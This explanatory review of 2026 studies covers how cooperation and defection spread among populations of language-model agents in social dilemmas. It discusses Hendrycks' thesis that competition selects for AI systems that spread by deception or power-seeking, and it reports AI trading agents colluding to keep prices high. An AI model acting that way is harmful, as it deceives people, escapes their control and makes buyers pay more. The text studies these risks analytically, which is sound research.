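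*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi when prompts evolved for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. Its stability depended heavily on the network and the language. This is evidence that cooperation can last, but not that it can start from defection. In another 2026 study, by Luis Celiktemel and others, selection between individual agents drove prompts into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial, which matches the theory of group competition.

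### Strategies facing an aggressive majority

In 2025 Richard Willis and others developed a test in which language models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and then turned them into code. It did this under three kinds of prompt: a plain prompt, one that disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation, and one that asked the model to criticise and improve its first attempt.

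Each simulated agent inherited an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and, for each match, drew a random strategy with that attitude. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Populations of 12 evolved under the Moran process until one attitude took over, with 500 runs for each setting. Some populations began with four agents of each attitude. Others began with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, so that aggression would take over in two-thirds of the runs by chance alone.

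From the aggressive start, aggression won less often than that for every model and prompt. It won between 12% of runs, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt, and 65%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt. When one move in ten went wrong, it won between 52% and 77% of runs.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test on four Chinese models. This time GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability would not be mistaken for differences in cooperativeness. From the aggressive start, aggressive agents won in 17% (Kimi K2.5, plain prompt) to 70% (GLM-5.1, disguised prompt) of runs, and in 55% to 80% with errors. When a second model coded a tenth of the strategies, aggressive agents won about as often from an equal start. But whether cooperative or neutral agents did better often changed, so the difference between those two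 means little here.

An aggressive strategy may sometimes cooperate. Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated in about 30% of their moves against cooperative ones. But under the plain prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies almost always defected, so its populations did start with a majority of defectors, eight out of twelve. Cooperative or neutral agents took over in 81% of those runs.

The experiments didn't include a lone cooperator, which would be a harder test, but the published payoffs are enough to estimate the outcome with the fixation formula for the Moran process. The estimates in the table treat neutral agents as cooperative.

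| Model and prompt | Aggression wins from 8 in 12, observed | Same, by the formula | Invasion barrier | One cooperator among 11 aggressive agents takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 12% | 13% | None: cooperation spreads | 41% |
| Qwen3-Max, plain | 19% | 20% | 0.05% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 65% | 64% | 28% | 6% |
| GLM-5.1, disguised | 70% | 65% | 29% | 6% |

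The formula comes close to the observed results, which is some reason to trust the last column. By luck alone, a single agent would take over the population 8% of the time. Selection would therefore help a lone cooperator in the first two cases and hold it back in the other two.

Claude's cooperative strategies earn 1.89 per round against its aggressive ones, while the aggressive ones earn 1.00 against one another, so a rare cooperator has an immediate advantage. Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies, like tit-for-tat, earn one point less over a whole game against a defector than another defector would. They therefore have to make up a certain share of the population before they earn more than defectors, but that share is small because the game is long. In games of ten rounds it would be 5.9%.

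Errors hurt these strategies, just as they hurt tit-for-tat. When one move in ten went wrong, aggressive strategies won 77% of Qwen3-Max's runs from the same starting point, up from 19%.

### Selection among whole models

Users rarely see an agent's strategy, but they can see which model others are using. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as the inherited type. They told each of six models to maximise its own points and measured what the models earned against one another in four social dilemmas. They then ran the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting from an equal mix of the six.

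In single-round games, the five newer models defected almost every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This population therefore started out mostly defecting, and selection increased defection by driving GPT-4o out. On a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games. In one version, the same agents met repeatedly, with a 0.8 probability of another round. In another, agents could let a mediator move for them. In a third, they could sign contracts that attached payments to moves.

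| Setting | Average score in the equal mix | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked less well. When agents changed partners every round but could see a partner's past moves, the average score was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The design of these games did not allow a replicator run.

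Some models did well in the initial equal mix but lost ground under selection. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. A model's early success may depend on partners that selection later removes. Across all the games with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning scored 1.14 at first and 1.00 after selection. The first score is more than an agent earns when everyone cooperates, so part of that payoff came at other agents' expense. A model can thus lead early in a mixed population by exploiting the others, as the predators in the stag hunt did before they ran out of naive cooperators.

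The success of repetition also depends on the initial mix of strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval* has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and games average five rounds, so tit-for-tat spreads against constant defection only if it starts above 25% of the population. If only one of the six models had reciprocated and the other five had always defected, reciprocators would have started at 17% and died out. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of their mechanisms, but note that universal defection remains one too.

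Larger groups fared worse in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or collective. Users played in groups of 4 or 64, compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more. They began with a mix of models and attitudes, so the population did not start out almost entirely selfish. In the groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate and payoffs were low.

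Group size matters in one of the games because contributors lose more in larger groups. A contribution of 1 produces 2 units, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back half a unit and loses half. In a group of 64, it gets back 1/32 and loses almost the whole contribution. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot retaliate against a particular defector.

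### Cooperation that doesn't adapt

The models in these experiments may also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player can add 2 units, 4 units or nothing to a common pool. The target is 120 units (20 per player), and if the group misses it, all the players lose whatever they have left with probability p. Reaching the target is best for the group only when p is above one half.

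Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could help nobody. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk and its usual share at every other level. Several models could correctly identify which choice had the higher expected payoff, but this had little effect on their contributions.

The models did react to their partners, though seldom in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five partners scripted to follow simple rules. The models made the best possible reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in each of those the best reply was the fair share they usually gave anyway. An agent that contributes by default looks like a cooperator among similar agents, but once others can exploit it, its survival depends on who else is in the population.

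Huynh and colleagues also worked out which model would become common if agents imitated those with higher payoffs. They assumed that new models appear very rarely, so the population starts each contest with only one model. When the risk was above zero, none of these models was a defector, because even Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, gave about 18 units on average when playing with copies of itself.

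In a population of six, where all the players are in the same game, selection gave Qwen3-235B the most weight. If five players contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. At a risk of 0.5, the five then expect to keep 10 units each and the sixth expects to keep 11. Holding back 2 units reduces the sixth player's expected payoff from 20 to 11, but that is still more than the other five expect. They are the only players it can be compared with, so they imitate it. At a risk of 0.9, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

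In a population of 30, agents play at many tables, and a player from a failed table can earn less than players elsewhere. At moderate and high risk, selection in this population favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly 20. This shift appeared with only seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both population sizes. These results hold for strong selection among these five models but can change if selection is weak or one of the models is missing.

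### The same dilemma in other units and languages

Rescaling every payoff doesn't change the outcome of the replicator equation, but it may change how a language model plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties, which the researchers multiplied by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

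| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Within each model, the size of the effect also varied about twofold with the language of the prompt. Han and colleagues warn against attributing this to culture, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but instructed agents to maximise a reward.

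This experiment had no selection and no starting mix of types, but it bears on the others because calculating a barrier from models' payoffs assumes that the models will keep playing the same way. Grok's cooperation rate, and therefore the payoffs its agents earn from one another, can change greatly when the same game uses smaller numbers. A barrier measured at one scale may therefore be wrong for another, even though the incentives are identical.

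Instructions are no more reliable as labels. In the experiment, half of the agents had prompts describing them as selfish, and half had prompts describing them as cooperative. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also did so overall at the larger scales, Qwen3-235B by 68 percentage points. The reasons are unknown, but the reversal shows that "selfish" prompts can spread in a population without defection spreading, so defection has to be measured from the agents' moves.

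Han and colleagues compared their results with a finite-population model in which agents copy others who earn more. In that model, larger payoffs act like stronger selection and make constant defection more common. Overall, the language models instead defected less as payoffs rose, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. A fixed language model's response to higher stakes is therefore a poor guide to what selection would do.

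### Does competition select for selfish AIs?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems and is likely to make them selfish. Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how much variants spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and companies under competitive pressure adopt whatever works best. Hendrycks expects that systems that promote their own spread, by deception or by gaining power if necessary, will displace those that hold back for the sake of others.

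Pilgrim and colleagues show that the three conditions are easy to create with prompts and a simple market. But which traits win depends on how each trait is related to fitness. In *CoopEval*, the same six models moved towards defection in single-round games and towards cooperation when the games were repeated.

Two meanings of "selfish" are also easy to confuse. An assistant that defects against another user's assistant may be serving its own user faithfully, and that user may recommend it for that reason. Hendrycks worries about systems that act against people in general, including their own users. The social-dilemma experiments mostly test the first kind.

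The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that AI systems resemble domesticated animals more than wild ones. Breeders selected dogs partly for being docile, and developers can select models for being obedient or harmless. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could become dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision, but they don't think competition between companies is enough to make AIs selfish.

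Developers can indeed change what counts as fitness. Suppose they copied cooperative agents more readily, by an amount equivalent to a payoff bonus of m. In a donation game with random pairing, cooperators would then spread from any starting share if m exceeded c, the payoff a cooperator gives up to help its partner.

But a developer that offers only cooperative assistants may lose users if its rivals offer assistants that exploit cooperative ones. Users who compare results will tend to switch to a rival, as they did in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. A developer has the most control when every supplier applies the same standard, or when users can't easily switch.

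Developers may also get traits they never chose, just as the market that charged for output produced wrong answers along with short ones. Selecting for harmlessness could therefore accidentally raise cooperation between agents, and selecting for getting users a better deal could accidentally lower it.

Another reply to Hendrycks is that AI agents often meet copies of themselves, so a model that defects harms its own copies. For example, one company might supply half of all agents in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, while all other agents defect. If the company makes its agents cooperate with everyone, each gives up 1 every time and receives 3 half the time, averaging 0.5 instead of 0. A company that cares about its customers' total payoff would therefore choose cooperation whenever its market share exceeded c/b, which is one third here.

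The agents of the cooperative company's rivals receive the same help but give none, so they average 1.5. If users switch to whichever model earns more, the company loses its customers, even though they did better than if everyone had defected. Meeting copies often is therefore enough to favor cooperation when a supplier decides for all its agents and looks at their total payoff, but not when users compare payoffs across suppliers, unless there is assortment or agents can inspect their partners. If the company's agents cooperated only with copies, its customers would average 1 and its rivals' customers 0.

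The experiments support a narrower claim than Hendrycks's. Selection on individual payoff favours defection when agents meet only once, or when groups are large and no agent can retaliate against a particular defector. It can favour cooperation among the same models when they meet repeatedly or can make binding agreements. None of the experiments lets agents gather resources or copy themselves without a person's permission. Hendrycks's worry and Boudry and Friederich's concession both concern that case.

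### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation helps the agents that take part but may harm others. Suppose two sellers serve ten buyers, and each seller charges either 10 or 6. If both charge 10, they share the buyers and earn 50 each. If one charges 6, it sells to everyone and earns 60 while the other earns nothing. If both charge 6, they earn 30 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. When both sellers switch from defecting to cooperating, they earn 40 more in total, and the buyers pay that extra 40.

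The conditions that help cooperation spread also help sellers collude to keep prices high. If the same two sellers set prices n times, tit-for-tat can spread among sellers that always charge the low price once its share of the population exceeds 1.5/n. That share is 15% for ten rounds and 1.5% for a hundred, so software that changes prices many times a day could sustain high prices even if few sellers used tit-for-tat at first. Contracts and mediators would also help a cartel.

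In 2026, Yingtao Tian documented collusion between two trading agents in a simulated market. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents coordinated their prices using strategic guidance that a language model had written. The guidance came from deliberate optimisation, so the case shows that such agents can collude, but not that selection among agents would make collusion common.

A regulator would want these agents to defect. Experiments on cooperation usually measure only the players' payoffs, so two sellers that always charged 10 would be scored as perfectly cooperative.
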